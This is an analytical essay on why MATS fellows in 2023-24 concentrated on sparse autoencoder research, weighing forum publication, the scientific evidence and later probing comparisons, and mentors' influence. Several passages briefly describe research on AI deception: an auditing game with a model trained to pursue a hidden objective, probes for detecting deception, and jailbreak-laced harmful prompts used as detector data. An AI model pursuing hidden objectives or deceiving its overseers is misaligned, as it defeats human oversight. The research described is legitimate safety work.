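Another researcher got worse reconstruction losses, and the cause took longer to find. That researcher thought the mistake was as likely to be their own as Bloom's. Bloom first blamed a difference in how the two programs handled the decoder's constant, then withdrew that explanation after checking more SAEs. Logan Riggs, another SAE researcher, traced the losses to the length of the test passages. The discussion also uncovered a mistake in how Bloom had calculated variance explained, but correcting it for the layers in question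 hardly changed the figures.

A conference reviewer would have replied months later and might never have run the code. On the forum, people who wanted to use the SAEs tested them immediately, and anyone could read their objections under the post. Quick release has this advantage only when readers are interested enough to check the work, as many were with SAEs in February 2024. A fellow working on a less popular topic could have posted just as quickly and had no one find the bug.

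Other researchers could also build on the results sooner. Krzyzanowski's tool for the fourth attention post used Bloom's SAEs to trace a latent back through the residual stream. Rajamanoharan's team at Google DeepMind built on an early draft of the attention paper when it trained attention-output SAEs on models of up to 7 billion parameters. The forum may have mattered little in that case, since Nanda supervised the fellows and co-wrote the team's paper.

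### Was SAE work faster than other work?

The Alignment Forum was open to every topic, so it can't explain by itself why fellows preferred SAEs. Vanessa Kosoy, a MATS mentor who works on mathematical theory, listed "multiple valuable alignment forum posts" among the benefits of mentoring.

SAE projects divided naturally into posts. Kissane and Krzyzanowski could have stopped after the two-layer model, after GPT-2 small or after the survey of heads and still had a complete result to publish. A fellow trying to prove a theorem may have nothing to post until the proof works. But someone training linear probes could also have published one model at a time, so this is an advantage over slow projects more than over other quick methods.

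Ten weeks seems to have been tight for many topics. Far more mentors expected MATS to advance their own research agendas than later said it had, and Rocket and colleagues think first-time mentors had hoped for more than a ten-week program could deliver. The format explanation would be stronger if SAE projects fell short less often than others, but the survey results aren't broken down by topic.

A better test would be whether SAE work reached peer-reviewed venues faster than other fellowship work, but Rocket and colleagues give no figures on this. The few SAE projects with known dates produced public results quickly, but it isn't clear that they also got through peer review quickly. The attention project took about five months from its first post to a paper, which appeared at an ICML 2024 workshop. Workshops usually accept shorter and more preliminary work than the main conference. In July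 2026, the workshop paper by Kissane and colleagues was still the only publication listed for Kissane in ML Anthology, an index of machine learning papers, though the index may be incomplete. BatchTopK also became a workshop paper, while the Matryoshka SAE paper reached the main ICML conference in 2025, the year after the first forum posts.

Someone could compare the topics starting from MATS's research page, which lists the attention paper by Kissane and colleagues among its alumni's work. They would need to find when each cohort paper's first result became public and when a venue accepted the paper, then compare SAE papers with other papers from the same mentor. They would also need to include projects that never became papers. If many SAE projects ended as forum posts, a list of published papers would make SAE work look more successful than it was.

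## The case for scientific merit: what was known then and what later tests found

When Nanda's applicants began their training phase in November 2023, two groups had just published evidence that SAEs could split a language model's activations into parts that people can understand. Anyone who found that evidence convincing had a reason to work on SAEs, regardless of the program's length. Later tests were much less encouraging, but their results weren't available to people choosing projects that winter.

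### The evidence in autumn 2023

Cunningham and colleagues compared SAE latents with other directions in the residual stream of Pythia-70M, including single coordinates, random directions and those found by principal component analysis and independent component analysis. They scored each direction by automated interpretation. GPT-4 wrote an explanation of the direction, GPT-3.5 used the explanation to predict activations, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. SAE latents scored far higher on average in the early layers. They scored about the same as independent component analysis in the second-to-last layer and had almost no advantage in the last. The scores were also modest, with the first five latents in one dictionary scoring between −0.11 and 0.57.

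A second test asked whether the latents affect what the model does, using the name-completion task that Kissane and Krzyzanowski later studied in GPT-2 small. The researchers ran Pythia-410M on a sentence where the right answer was, for example, "Bob", and on a copy with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob". They then copied the values of some latents from the second run into the first:

$$x' = x + \sum_{j \in F} (\bar{c}_j - c_j)\, d_j$$

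Here $x$ is the original activation vector, $c_j$ and $\bar{c}_j$ are the values of latent $j$ in the first and second runs, $d_j$ is its decoder direction, and $F$ is the set of latents to copy. If a few latents represent the name, copying them should make the model predict "Vanessa". In the layer the researchers examined most closely, they needed to copy fewer SAE latents than principal components to get equally close to the second run's predictions. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage.

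The formula adds only the change in the latents and leaves unchanged the part of $x$ that the SAE failed to reconstruct, so reconstruction error can't have caused the effect. In their survey of 138 studies, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) recommend this way of editing activations, but also describe a problem it doesn't solve, which Makelov and colleagues identified in 2024. A direction can combine a part that tracks a concept but doesn't affect the output with a part that affects the output but is normally inactive. Copying the direction then changes the answer by a route the model doesn't ordinarily use. The name experiment therefore showed that researchers could change the model's answer through a few latents, but left some doubt about whether the model normally uses them in the same way.

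Bricken and colleagues worked on a smaller language model, with one layer and 512 MLP neurons, but they examined its latents more thoroughly. One researcher scored latents and neurons for interpretability without knowing which were which. He looked at weak activations as well as strong ones, to avoid the bias of judging by top examples alone. The team considered a score above 8 quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, meaning he couldn't form a hypothesis about a typical neuron. In another test, Claude read an explanation of a latent or neuron and judged whether it would promote a given output word. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

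The SAE also revealed things the researchers hadn't looked for. Base64 is a way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A dictionary of 512 latents had one latent for base64 strings, and the dictionary of 4,096 had three. One responded mainly to letters in such strings and another to digits. The researchers couldn't explain the third at first, but they eventually noticed that it responded to base64 strings that decode to ordinary text. To train a linear probe for this distinction, they would have had to think of it first.

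Both papers reported serious shortcomings. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations in one layer of Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstruction, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Bricken and colleagues recovered 79% of the MLP's contribution to the model's predictions with their main SAE and 94.5% with one that had 131,072 latents. They also looked for a single measure of whether an SAE was working, but found none that satisfied them.

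Anthropic was nevertheless optimistic about larger models. Its announcement of the results, *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, described the next main obstacle to interpreting large language models as "engineering rather than science". This was a bold conclusion to draw from a one-layer model. If it was right, the scientific uncertainty was resolved, and the remaining work was to train bigger SAEs and examine the features they learned.

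### DNA sequencing and easy discoveries

Joseph Bloom drew on his earlier work as a computational biologist when he compared SAEs to DNA sequencing. In *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* he called SAEs a major scientific breakthrough. Some cancer therapies had depended on detailed knowledge of what happens inside cells, and he thought treating some kinds of AI misalignment might likewise require seeing inside the model. He also liked that SAEs need no labels, so they might find the right concepts even if their users started with the wrong ones.

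If SAEs really were like a new sequencing machine, their first users would find many things easily. Bloom wrote that there was probably a lot of "low hanging fruit" and suggested projects for beginners, such as studying which latents tend to be active together or finding latents that recur from one layer to the next. This argument is partly about merit and partly about format, because a question that no one has asked can be both valuable and quick to answer. A fellow with only ten weeks could reasonably start with such questions, as could a scientist with ten years. But such questions run out, so the argument was stronger in early 2024 than a year later.

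Bloom saw a weakness in his own comparison. If a sequencing machine made so many errors that a bacterium couldn't live with the DNA sequence the machine produced, he wrote, a biologist couldn't be sure the machine was working. He therefore thought it was important to learn why language models predict text worse from an SAE's output than from the real activations.

### The laboratories' larger bets

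If merit explains the fellows' choice, researchers without their deadlines should have chosen SAEs too. Within ten months of Anthropic's first paper, three AI companies had trained SAEs on large language models:

| Date | Laboratory | Language model | Latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Anthropic | one-layer model | up to 131,072 in one SAE |
| May 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3 Sonnet | up to about 34 million in one SAE |
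| June 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4 | 16 million in one SAE |
| July 2024 | Google DeepMind | Gemma 2 | over 30 million across the main release |

In May 2024, Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) described latents in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Some of them concerned behaviour that AI safety researchers care about. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) picked out latents for sycophantic praise, sarcastic praise and saying "me too" in sympathy. These were closer to a safety problem than the latents for presidents and apologies in Bloom's dashboards.

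In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained OpenAI's SAE on activations from 40 billion tokens, more than 130 times as many as Bloom used for each of his. Reconstruction improved predictably as they changed the number of latents and the sparsity, and few latents died even in the largest SAEs. This supported Anthropic's view that scaling up SAEs was an engineering problem.

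The ten-week length of the fellowships can't explain investments like these. But the investments are weaker evidence of merit than three separate decisions would be, because the people involved knew each other's work and sometimes moved between groups. Google DeepMind's decision is the least independent, because Nanda led its interpretability team and co-wrote Gemma Scope while he was mentoring fellows. If he had overestimated SAEs, his team and his fellows would probably have made the same mistake.

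Anthropic's and OpenAI's decisions were more independent of MATS, but they still had links to it. Hoagy Cunningham, the first author of the 2023 paper with a MATS affiliation, was also an author of *Scaling Monosemanticity*. In the 2023 paper, Cunningham and colleagues thank Leo Gao for feedback on drafts, and Jeff Wu and Henk Tillman for discussions. Gao, Wu and Tillman later co-wrote OpenAI's SAE paper. Bricken and colleagues describe early work by the group behind the other founding study as independent of theirs, but both groups were responding to *Toy Models of Superposition*, which Anthropic researchers had published in 2022.

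Each laboratory could have used its researchers and computers for other work, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had any reason to follow a MATS syllabus. The laboratories' investments show that well-informed people with more money and time than the fellows also thought SAEs were promising. Those investments can't have persuaded the fellows of December 2023, because only one paper in the table, Anthropic's first, was out by then.

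### A reasonable choice for one pair

A pair starting a research sprint that December had good reason to work on SAEs. Two studies had found latents that were easier for people to understand than neurons, and both had changed a model's output by changing latents. Nobody knew whether these results would hold in larger models, but a pair could learn something about that within two weeks for less than $200. A disappointing answer would also have been useful, because many researchers were deciding whether to work on SAEs.

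The main thing missing from the case was a comparison with simpler tools on a practical task. Cunningham and colleagues had compared SAEs with other ways of finding directions without labels, and Bricken and colleagues had compared them with neurons. Neither group had tested whether a linear probe would do a useful task better than an SAE, although researchers had used linear probes on neural networks since at least 2016. An optimist could reply that a method only months old deserved some time to improve before being judged against established tools.

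That reply was convincing in December 2023 but became less so as more people joined. Researchers can learn a lot from the first few projects on a new method, but they learn less from the fiftieth unless earlier ones have confirmed that the method is useful. So each pair could have chosen sensibly, given what it knew, even though the field as a whole put too many people on SAEs before anyone had compared them carefully with probes. The large comparisons came out in early 2025.

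### Linear probes and harmful requests

Smith and colleagues, the team behind Gemma Scope, ran one of these comparisons. They reasoned that if SAEs would one day help with ambitious goals such as detecting a deceptive model, SAEs should already make some smaller task easier. They looked for a downstream task, meaning one that can be described without mentioning interpretability, and chose detecting harmful user requests.

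Their training set had 4,046 prompts. The harmful ones came from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. The researchers added jailbreaks (wording meant to trick a model into complying) to some of the harmful prompts. They also made harmless prompts that looked harmful, for instance by asking only how many words a dangerous request contained. Another 3,850 prompts came from other sources and used different jailbreaks and disguises. A probe that had learned patterns specific to the training set, rather than harmful intent, should do worse on these.

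The researchers measured each probe by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. An ordinary linear probe on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the new prompts.

Smith and colleagues expected probes built on a few SAE latents to do better than an ordinary probe on new prompts. They thought harmful intent would be a simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger and violence, and that a probe restricted to those would have less opportunity to learn irrelevant patterns. But although probes that used five or more latents were nearly perfect on prompts like those in training, they did worse than the ordinary probe on new ones. Single latents did worse still, although the best came close in some cases.

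The team suspected that the comparison might be unfair, because the Gemma Scope SAEs had not been trained on conversations written by the chat model. Further training on such conversations improved the SAE probes but didn't close the gap. The gap came partly from information that the SAEs lost. When the researchers trained a linear probe on an SAE's reconstruction instead of the real activations, its AUROC was only 0.002 lower on held-out prompts of the familiar kind, but 0.048 lower on the new ones. After the further training, the drop on new prompts was still 0.039.

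SAEs had also helped the researchers find a flaw in their data. Early in the project, one of the latents that best separated the two collections turned out to respond to question marks. The harmless collection included questions and the harmful one contained only instructions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting questions. The researchers removed such differences before the final comparison, which also helped the linear probe. They say this put SAEs at a slight disadvantage, but they think they would probably have found the problem by other means, given more time.

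Smith and colleagues called the result disheartening but said it wouldn't have changed their plans by itself. They were also influenced by negative results on other tasks, known flaws such as feature absorption, and how few practical successes anyone had found after so much work. They argued that the best justification for investing this heavily in SAEs had been the hope that they would transform interpretability. That now looked unlikely, so they speculated that the field was somewhat "over invested" in SAEs, though they still expected SAEs to be useful in some situations.

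### The test on 113 datasets

A single task might have been a bad fit for SAEs, so Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes on 113 datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. The tasks ranged from recognising front-page headlines to telling whether one sentence follows logically from another. Most of the experiments used Gemma 2 9B and the Gemma Scope SAEs.

Each SAE probe was a classifier trained on the 16 or 128 SAE latents whose average values differed most between the two classes. The latent values came from running each training text through the language model and encoding the activations at the text's last token with the SAE. The alternatives were five standard methods applied to the raw activations, including logistic regression, the usual kind of linear probe.

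A researcher who tries enough SAE probes will find some that beat the alternatives on the test data by luck. To prevent this, Kantamneni and colleagues picked the method that did best on validation data and only then measured its score on the test data. They compared the results with and without SAE probes among the options. Suppose that on one dataset logistic regression scores 0.90 on the validation data and 0.89 on the test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87. They would pick the SAE probe, so including it would lower the final score from 0.89 to 0.87.

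When labels were noisy or the test texts had changed, the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, because validation data resembling the training data would have been misleading.

| Condition | What the researchers varied | Effect of using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | up to 1,024 balanced training examples | chosen on 14 of 113 datasets; average score slightly lower |
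| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | no average improvement |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples in one class | no average improvement |
| Label noise | up to half of the training labels corrupted | no average improvement |
| Covariate shift | test texts in another language or altered in other ways, on 8 datasets | often worse than logistic regression |

The researchers had expected SAEs to help most in difficult conditions, such as few examples or unreliable labels, because a probe that starts from meaningful concepts should have less to learn. One latent shows what went wrong. It was described as responding to mentions of living rooms, and it could detect the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99. When the test texts were translated into French, this fell to 0.64, because the latent didn't respond to the French phrase at all. The description was accurate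 for English text, and no English dashboard would have shown this limit.

These results seemed to conflict with an earlier Anthropic finding that SAE probes had a slight advantage. Anthropic's probes used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, rather than its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 of their datasets, the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when they let the competing method use the whole text too, with a probe that learns which tokens to pay attention to. Much of the apparent advantage had come from comparing a method that reads the whole text with one that reads a single token.

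They also tested eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024, including BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. Newer designs did slightly better as probes, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. This is disappointing for the many projects that had improved SAEs one variant at a time, although those designs may have improved in ways that probing doesn't measure.

Kantamneni and colleagues say that even an SAE with exactly the right concepts might help only a little with probing, and that more work on SAE probes could improve them. They did the project in MATS, with Nanda as the senior author, so a fellowship could also accommodate a thorough test against strong alternatives. But Nanda and Rajamanoharan also worked on the Google DeepMind study, so the two negative results are not fully independent of each other. The same was true of Gemma Scope and the fellows' SAE projects. Smith and colleagues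 also cite other groups' work, including a finding by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception, and negative results on steering from Wu and colleagues.

### An objection to the probing tests

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, replied to the Google DeepMind team that probing was the wrong test of an SAE. He argued that even if an SAE split every activation perfectly into understandable concepts and lost nothing, a probe on a few of its latents might generalize to new data no better than an ordinary linear probe. In his view, the experiments tested whether classifiers work better when they depend on a few understandable concepts, which could be false however good the SAE is.

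One of the team answered that people cared about detecting harmful intent, so it counted against SAEs if linear probes could do it and SAEs couldn't. This researcher would have accepted a slightly worse result, but the size of the gap suggested to them that the SAE had failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't a single concept in the model or because the SAE was bad. Smith and colleagues had become less sure that a perfect SAE should outperform linear probes.

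Marks's objection is reasonable as a point about SAE theory, because the probing studies can't show that SAEs decompose activations badly. But they do show that a fellow who wanted to build a detector in 2025 should usually have started with a linear probe. That finding matters to anyone who had justified SAE research by its practical benefits.

People's disappointment with the results also depended on what they had hoped for. In their 2023 paper, Cunningham and colleagues mentioned the "ambitious dream" of listing every feature in a model and using the list to guarantee that the model wouldn't deceive anyone. Marks thought people with this hope probably did have to change their minds. He had always treated SAEs as a sophisticated kind of clustering, with some connection to how the model works, and had assumed that if detailed interpretability could ever be useful, a vague version should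 be useful already.

Marks expected most of the benefit to come from cases where nobody can collect the labelled data a probe needs. In the gender and profession test that SAEBench later adopted, a person can read the latents and switch off the gender ones without data that separate gender from profession. But researchers later found that deleting gendered words from the texts also worked well. Marks accepted that the task had been easier than he thought, but still believed the approach would matter for harder ones. Another commenter doubted that researchers would often lack the data, since they could put the same effort into creating it.

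### Finding what nobody had labelled

The best evidence in favour of SAEs comes from tasks where people don't know what they are looking for. In an auditing game that Marks and colleagues published in March 2025, four teams investigated a language model that other researchers had trained to pursue a hidden objective. Three teams found it, and SAEs were among the methods that helped. The teams could not have trained a linear probe for the objective, because they didn't know what it was.

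However, semantic search, which finds passages by their meaning, also worked well when the researchers applied it to the model's training data. Marks concluded that it was easier to learn about a model from its training data than he had realised. This mainly lowered his opinion of interpretability in general, rather than of SAEs in particular. The approach also requires access to the training data, which outside auditors often lack.

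In their position paper for ICML 2026, Peng and colleagues reconcile the positive and negative results by separating the discovery of unknown concepts from tasks such as probing, where someone has already defined the concept. The uses they propose include auditing AI systems and finding patterns in data from the social and health sciences. Their distinction fits much of the evidence. The question-mark latent revealed a flaw that the dataset's users hadn't suspected, and the third base64 latent picked out a kind of text that Bricken and colleagues hadn't thought to look for.

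Kantamneni and colleagues had similar successes. CoLA is a widely used collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A latent that responds to bad grammar often didn't match these labels, and in many of those cases the label was wrong. When three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, the result differed from the label 25% of the time. In another dataset, the researchers noticed from a punctuation latent that AI-written texts were more likely to end in a full stop and human-written ones in a space. They found that a logistic regression probe could reveal both problems, for example by running it over other text and looking at where it was most active.

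These comparisons don't settle which method is better for discovery. The researchers used SAEs to find the problems, then tried logistic regression when they already knew what there was to find. A fairer test would give each person an unfamiliar dataset and only one of the methods, then count the real problems found with each method in the same time. On the evidence so far, SAEs can be a convenient way to explore a dataset or a model, but it isn't clear that they find much that simpler methods would miss.

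A 2026 result agrees with the earlier ones on tasks where the goal is known. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a comparison from CLaS-Bench, a test of how well researchers can make Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language. Steering with the average difference in raw activations scored 84.5, and the same technique applied to SAE latents scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, which may explain part of the gap.

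Lamsiyah and colleagues also describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues with 128 known, artificial concepts. A TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of the concepts when it could use 20 latents at a time, but only 23.4% when it could use 50. A newer design recovered all of them when its settings matched how often the concepts occurred, and 3.9% when the settings didn't match. A bad result in a real language model could therefore come from the wrong settings rather than a limit of the method. But researchers don't know how often a real model's concepts occur, and they have no known answer to check their settings against.

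By October 2026, SAEs had not produced the complete and reliable account of a model that their most ambitious supporters hoped for in 2023. They had usually performed worse than simpler methods at detecting or controlling something already specified. They have been useful for exploration, though this is a smaller benefit than those supporters hoped for. These results don't make the first SAE projects a mistake, since no one could have learned how far the method would go without trying it. But they do weaken the scientific case for continuing to improve reconstruction through 2024 without also checking whether the better SAEs were more useful.

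## The case for mentors' choice: who set the projects

Most MATS fellows settled the broad direction of their research before they arrived, when they chose which mentors to apply to. MATS had already chosen the mentors by then, so the mentors' own interest in SAEs may have mattered more than the fellowship's ten-week length.

### How a topic reached a fellow

For the winter of 2023-24, prospective mentors filled in a form, which the MATS leadership reviewed. Rocket and colleagues list six things the leadership considered:

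- how much additional support for the mentor's research agenda would reduce catastrophic risk from AI
- what trusted experts thought of the person and the agenda
- how much the field might learn from exploring the agenda, including whether it could lead to a new paradigm
- how much experience the person had in research and mentoring
- how the person would spend the time without support from MATS
- how supporting the person would shape ideas and talent across AI safety

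None of the six refers to how long a project takes or whether a newcomer could finish it. The leadership wanted a "diverse portfolio of research bets", so a mentor's value also depended on which other mentors it had already chosen.

The program took on 23 mentors (MATS sometimes gives the total as 20), seven of whom had mentored at MATS before. It couldn't afford as many fellows as the mentors wanted, so the leadership gave each place to the mentor for whom one more fellow seemed most valuable. An experienced mentor might get four fellows before a newcomer got one, but the newcomer could get a first fellow before the experienced mentor got an eighth.

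Mentors then picked their own fellows. In a funding appeal on Manifund, MATS said it defers to mentors on selection instead of choosing applicants itself and pairing them with mentors later. The entry tasks were specialised: David Dalrymple, who works on formal verification, asked applicants for their favourite definition of a stochastic hybrid system, and Nanda set a small research problem in mechanistic interpretability. Anyone who did well on Nanda's problem had already shown an interest in the field, so he could end up with ten interpretability researchers without assigning anyone a topic.

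Once fellows had joined, most mentors "shaped" their projects, and some assigned a topic or offered a list. Mentors at New York University let fellows choose from the group's projects or propose one that matched a mentor's interests. The amount of guidance varied a lot. One fellow said they would have done far less valuable research without their mentor's advice on directions. Another complained that the direction was left open and they were mostly on their own.

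Mentors also had a reason to keep projects close to their own research. In a survey, 74% of the mentors who responded said mentoring took time from projects they were already pursuing outside MATS. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a mentor that winter, was pleased to make progress on ideas he thought important but hadn't had time for. Another mentor credited an earlier MATS cohort with "the whole line of steering vectors". Steering vectors took even fewer resources to produce than SAEs, so fellows in a short program could develop a quite different method if their mentor was interested in it.

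MATS has since taken back some of the mentors' control over admissions. *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, an analysis of MATS's selection data, reports that each mentor's group reviewed its own applicants in the seventh and eighth cohorts, but that MATS reviewed them centrally by the tenth, in summer 2026. Mentors still had most of the say in the fifth cohort, in the winter of 2023-24.

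### Nanda's ten fellows

Nanda had 10 of the 63 fellows, while the average mentor had fewer than three. His teaching also reached many people he didn't take on. Thirty trainees attended the training phase, along with 14 auditors who, according to Rocket and colleagues, knew they couldn't advance. As many as 44 people could therefore hear his lecture on SAEs before the two-week sprint reduced the group to ten. By August 2025, Nanda had mentored about 50 junior researchers over three years and supervised more than 30 MATS papers.

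Many of the best-known SAE projects by fellows came from his group. He co-wrote the papers on transcoders, attention-output SAEs, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. The 2023 paper by Cunningham and colleagues is an exception, but Lee Sharkey, another MATS mentor, co-wrote it. One would expect this clustering if mentors set the topics, although well-known papers aren't a random sample of fellows' projects.

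Garriga-Alonso makes the most direct case for Nanda's influence, attributing much of the method's popularity to "Neel Nanda's charisma and sheer amount of excitable young people he was mentoring". Nanda's charisma could persuade researchers to try SAEs even if they never joined MATS. Mentoring many fellows could increase the output of SAE papers without persuading anyone outside the group, and each paper would make the method look more established to the next applicant.

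Garriga-Alonso was close enough to MATS to have seen this happen, but he gives no figures, and he says he didn't follow the excitement at its peak in 2024. His account also includes Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude that Anthropic briefly released. Anthropic had amplified a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, which made the model talk about the bridge constantly. A demonstration like that could have attracted newcomers who had never heard of Nanda. Garriga-Alonso still considers SAEs promising, so he evidently doesn't think a mentor's charisma made people enthusiastic about a worthless method.

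Nanda's group can't have done all the interpretability work in the cohort. In the discussion below the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, Ryan Kidd, who managed and edited the report, put interpretability at 44% of fellows' research. That would be about 28 people, 18 of whom must have had mentors other than Nanda. Some of those 18 probably never trained an SAE, since interpretability also includes probes, steering vectors and theoretical work. MATS gave no separate figure for SAEs, so Nanda's share of the SAE projects could have been much larger than his share of all interpretability projects.

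### MATS tries to change the mix

Interpretability took up the whole first day of the two-day symposium. Rocket and colleagues report that it featured in 52% of presentations, and mechanistic interpretability in 37% of talks. These figures are compatible with Kidd's 44%, because a talk could feature interpretability without being mainly about it, and the number of talks may have differed from the number of fellows.

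The MATS staff thought mechanistic interpretability had been "relatively over-represented". They planned to reduce its share in the next program and to support more research on evaluations, scalable oversight (supervising AI systems on work that people can't easily check) and control (preventing harm even from a model that is trying to cause it). They estimated that AI safety had about 500 technical researchers. With a cohort of 60 fellows, they warned, supporting too many mentors with the same style of research might unintentionally steer the whole field.

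The shares for neighbouring cohorts use several different measures:

| Cohort | What MATS counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | final projects involving mechanistic interpretability | about 20% |
| Winter 2023-24 | talks featuring mechanistic interpretability | 37% |
| Winter 2023-24 | presentations featuring any interpretability | 52% |
| Winter 2023-24 | fellows' research on any interpretability | 44% |
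| Summer 2024 | planned share of fellows' research on any interpretability | 35% |
| Winter 2024-25 | fellows with an interpretability mentor | 23% |

The last three rows are the easiest to compare, and they suggest that MATS did what it had planned. But the summer cohort was larger, with about 90 fellows and 40 mentors according to MATS, and 35% of 90 is about 32 people, slightly more than the 28 of the previous winter. The number of mechanistic interpretability mentors also seems to have grown. One summer mentor counted 11 out of 39, compared with about 8 out of 23 in the winter. So at first MATS lowered the share of interpretability by adding mentors in other areas, without cutting back on interpretability.

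The following winter, the number of fellows in interpretability fell too, to 18 out of 77. By then MATS had a new way of choosing mentors. *MATS mentor selection*, written mainly by Daniel Filan of MATS, describes it as a "chain of trust" in which MATS chooses advisors, the advisors choose mentors, and the mentors choose fellows, who often choose the specific project. For the winter of 2024-25, 87 people applied to be mentors and asked for a total of 223 fellows, but MATS expected to admit 80. Twelve advisors rated the applicants from 1 to 10. MATS generally accepted applicants who averaged 7 or more, and took some who averaged between 5 and 7 to make the research more diverse.

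| Research track | Mentor applicants | Accepted mentors | Fellows | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 24 | 2.2 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 17 | 2.1 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 18 | 2.6 |
| AI agency | 15 | 6 | 10 | 1.7 |
| Governance | 15 | 6 | 8 | 1.3 |

Interpretability had the most mentor applicants but the lowest acceptance rate, at 29%, compared with 61% for oversight and control. The advisors weren't hostile to the subject, since six of the twelve worked on some kind of interpretability, including Nanda and Sharkey. MATS ignored any ratings that advisors gave themselves. The accepted interpretability mentors had more fellows each than mentors in any other track, which partly offset the low acceptance rate.

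MATS could therefore halve interpretability's share of a cohort within a year by changing its mentors, while keeping the research phase at about ten weeks. This is good evidence that the choice of mentors strongly affects a cohort's broad topics. It is much weaker evidence about SAEs, because a mentor could stop working on SAEs and stay in the interpretability track, as Nanda's case shows.

### Nanda loses some of his enthusiasm

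In his February 2025 call for applications to the summer program, Nanda wrote that he had been "predominantly interested in Sparse Autoencoder projects" in previous rounds but was now less excited about them. He thought SAEs were unlikely to be a "silver bullet" and expected to supervise a wider range of projects, though he would still accept applicants who wanted to work on SAEs.

Nanda decided who joined his group, and he had mainly wanted SAE projects. This is the most direct evidence that a mentor's preference affected which projects fellows did. An applicant who knew his preference had an obvious reason to propose an SAE project, and one who didn't would have found out during the training phase.

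His reasons for changing his mind were mostly scientific. He suspected that researchers' explanations of latents were often too general, and he worried that automated interpretation gave high scores even for language models with random weights. He also wanted someone to test whether superposition, the hypothesis on which SAEs depend, occurs in language models. The SAE projects that still interested him most were attempts to measure or fix such problems. Outside SAEs, he asked for attempts to do a practical task better than methods that don't use interpretability, since otherwise it was hard to tell whether the research had achieved anything. Google DeepMind announced its negative results on harmful requests the following month.

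Even after Nanda lost his enthusiasm for SAEs, his new list still suggested subjects that a fellow new to the field could study with limited resources. He recommended studying reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, and said that versions with only 1.5 billion weights had made them quite tractable. He noted that the most interesting behaviour tends to occur in the largest models, but advised against running a model with 405 billion weights without experience.

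His fellows' topics changed too. By August 2025, some summer fellows had studied models that learn to write faulty code and then behave badly in unrelated situations, and others had looked for new ways to interpret reasoning models. Nanda told the next applicants that SAEs were a useful tool but that people could easily waste effort on them when a simpler method would do. He still selected fellows through a two-week sprint in pairs, and the research phase was slightly longer than before, at twelve weeks. If the schedule alone had made fellows choose SAEs, most of them should have kept doing so.

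Sharkey, another mentor, helped start SAE research but later turned away from it, as Nanda did. Garriga-Alonso reports that Sharkey's group gave up on SAEs because of its theoretical views about how transformers represent concepts. The reasons he describes had nothing to do with how long a project takes. The group now works on splitting a model's weights, rather than its activations, into parts.

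### Why mentors and fellows wanted SAEs

The mentors' choice of SAEs still needs explaining, and their reasons could have come from either of the other explanations. Nanda's Google DeepMind team had no ten-week deadline and still invested heavily in SAEs, so he presumably believed in their merit. He also needed about five projects that could run in parallel with little supervision, and SAEs met that need. He gave both kinds of reason for funding McGrath's project on Manifund.

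MATS staff had a similar mixture of reasons for the program as a whole. When someone suggested that MATS focused too much on projects with clear feedback loops, one staff member replied that projects which often "touch reality" tend to offer the highest expected value for reducing risk from AI. On this view, quick feedback is part of a project's merit, so mentors have a reason to prefer it beyond meeting a deadline.

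Fellows also had their own preferences. MATS found that interpretability was the most popular topic among both 1,331 applicants to its next two programs and 54 prospective mentors. Some fellows arrived with relevant experience. According to MATS, Adam Karvonen had done independent interpretability research before joining in summer 2024, and Can Rager, who was in the same cohort, had already worked on *Sparse Feature Circuits*. That project used SAE latents to trace how a language model reaches its answer, so Rager didn't need a mentor to introduce him to SAEs. He and Karvonen later worked together on SAEBench.

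Fellows' answers from the winter of 2023-24 are consistent with this. When Rocket and colleagues asked what they would have done without MATS, 24% said independent alignment research without a mentor and 13% said independent research with one. One fellow expected to have done similar research with less mentorship. But another expected to have worked on a less exciting project at a university, and 21% would have worked at technology companies outside alignment. For many fellows, then, MATS changed much more than the choice of method.

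Fellows may also have chosen SAEs to help them get jobs. Akash, who works in AI policy, noted in a comment on the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that the three most popular employers in a survey before the career fair were Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, all of which were using SAEs by the summer of 2024. Kidd explained that many fellows worked on subjects for which these companies had world-leading teams. Akash replied that the influence probably ran both ways, because people who want to work at a company also take up the research it does. A fellow with this motive would have chosen SAEs under any mentor who allowed it, in a program of any length.

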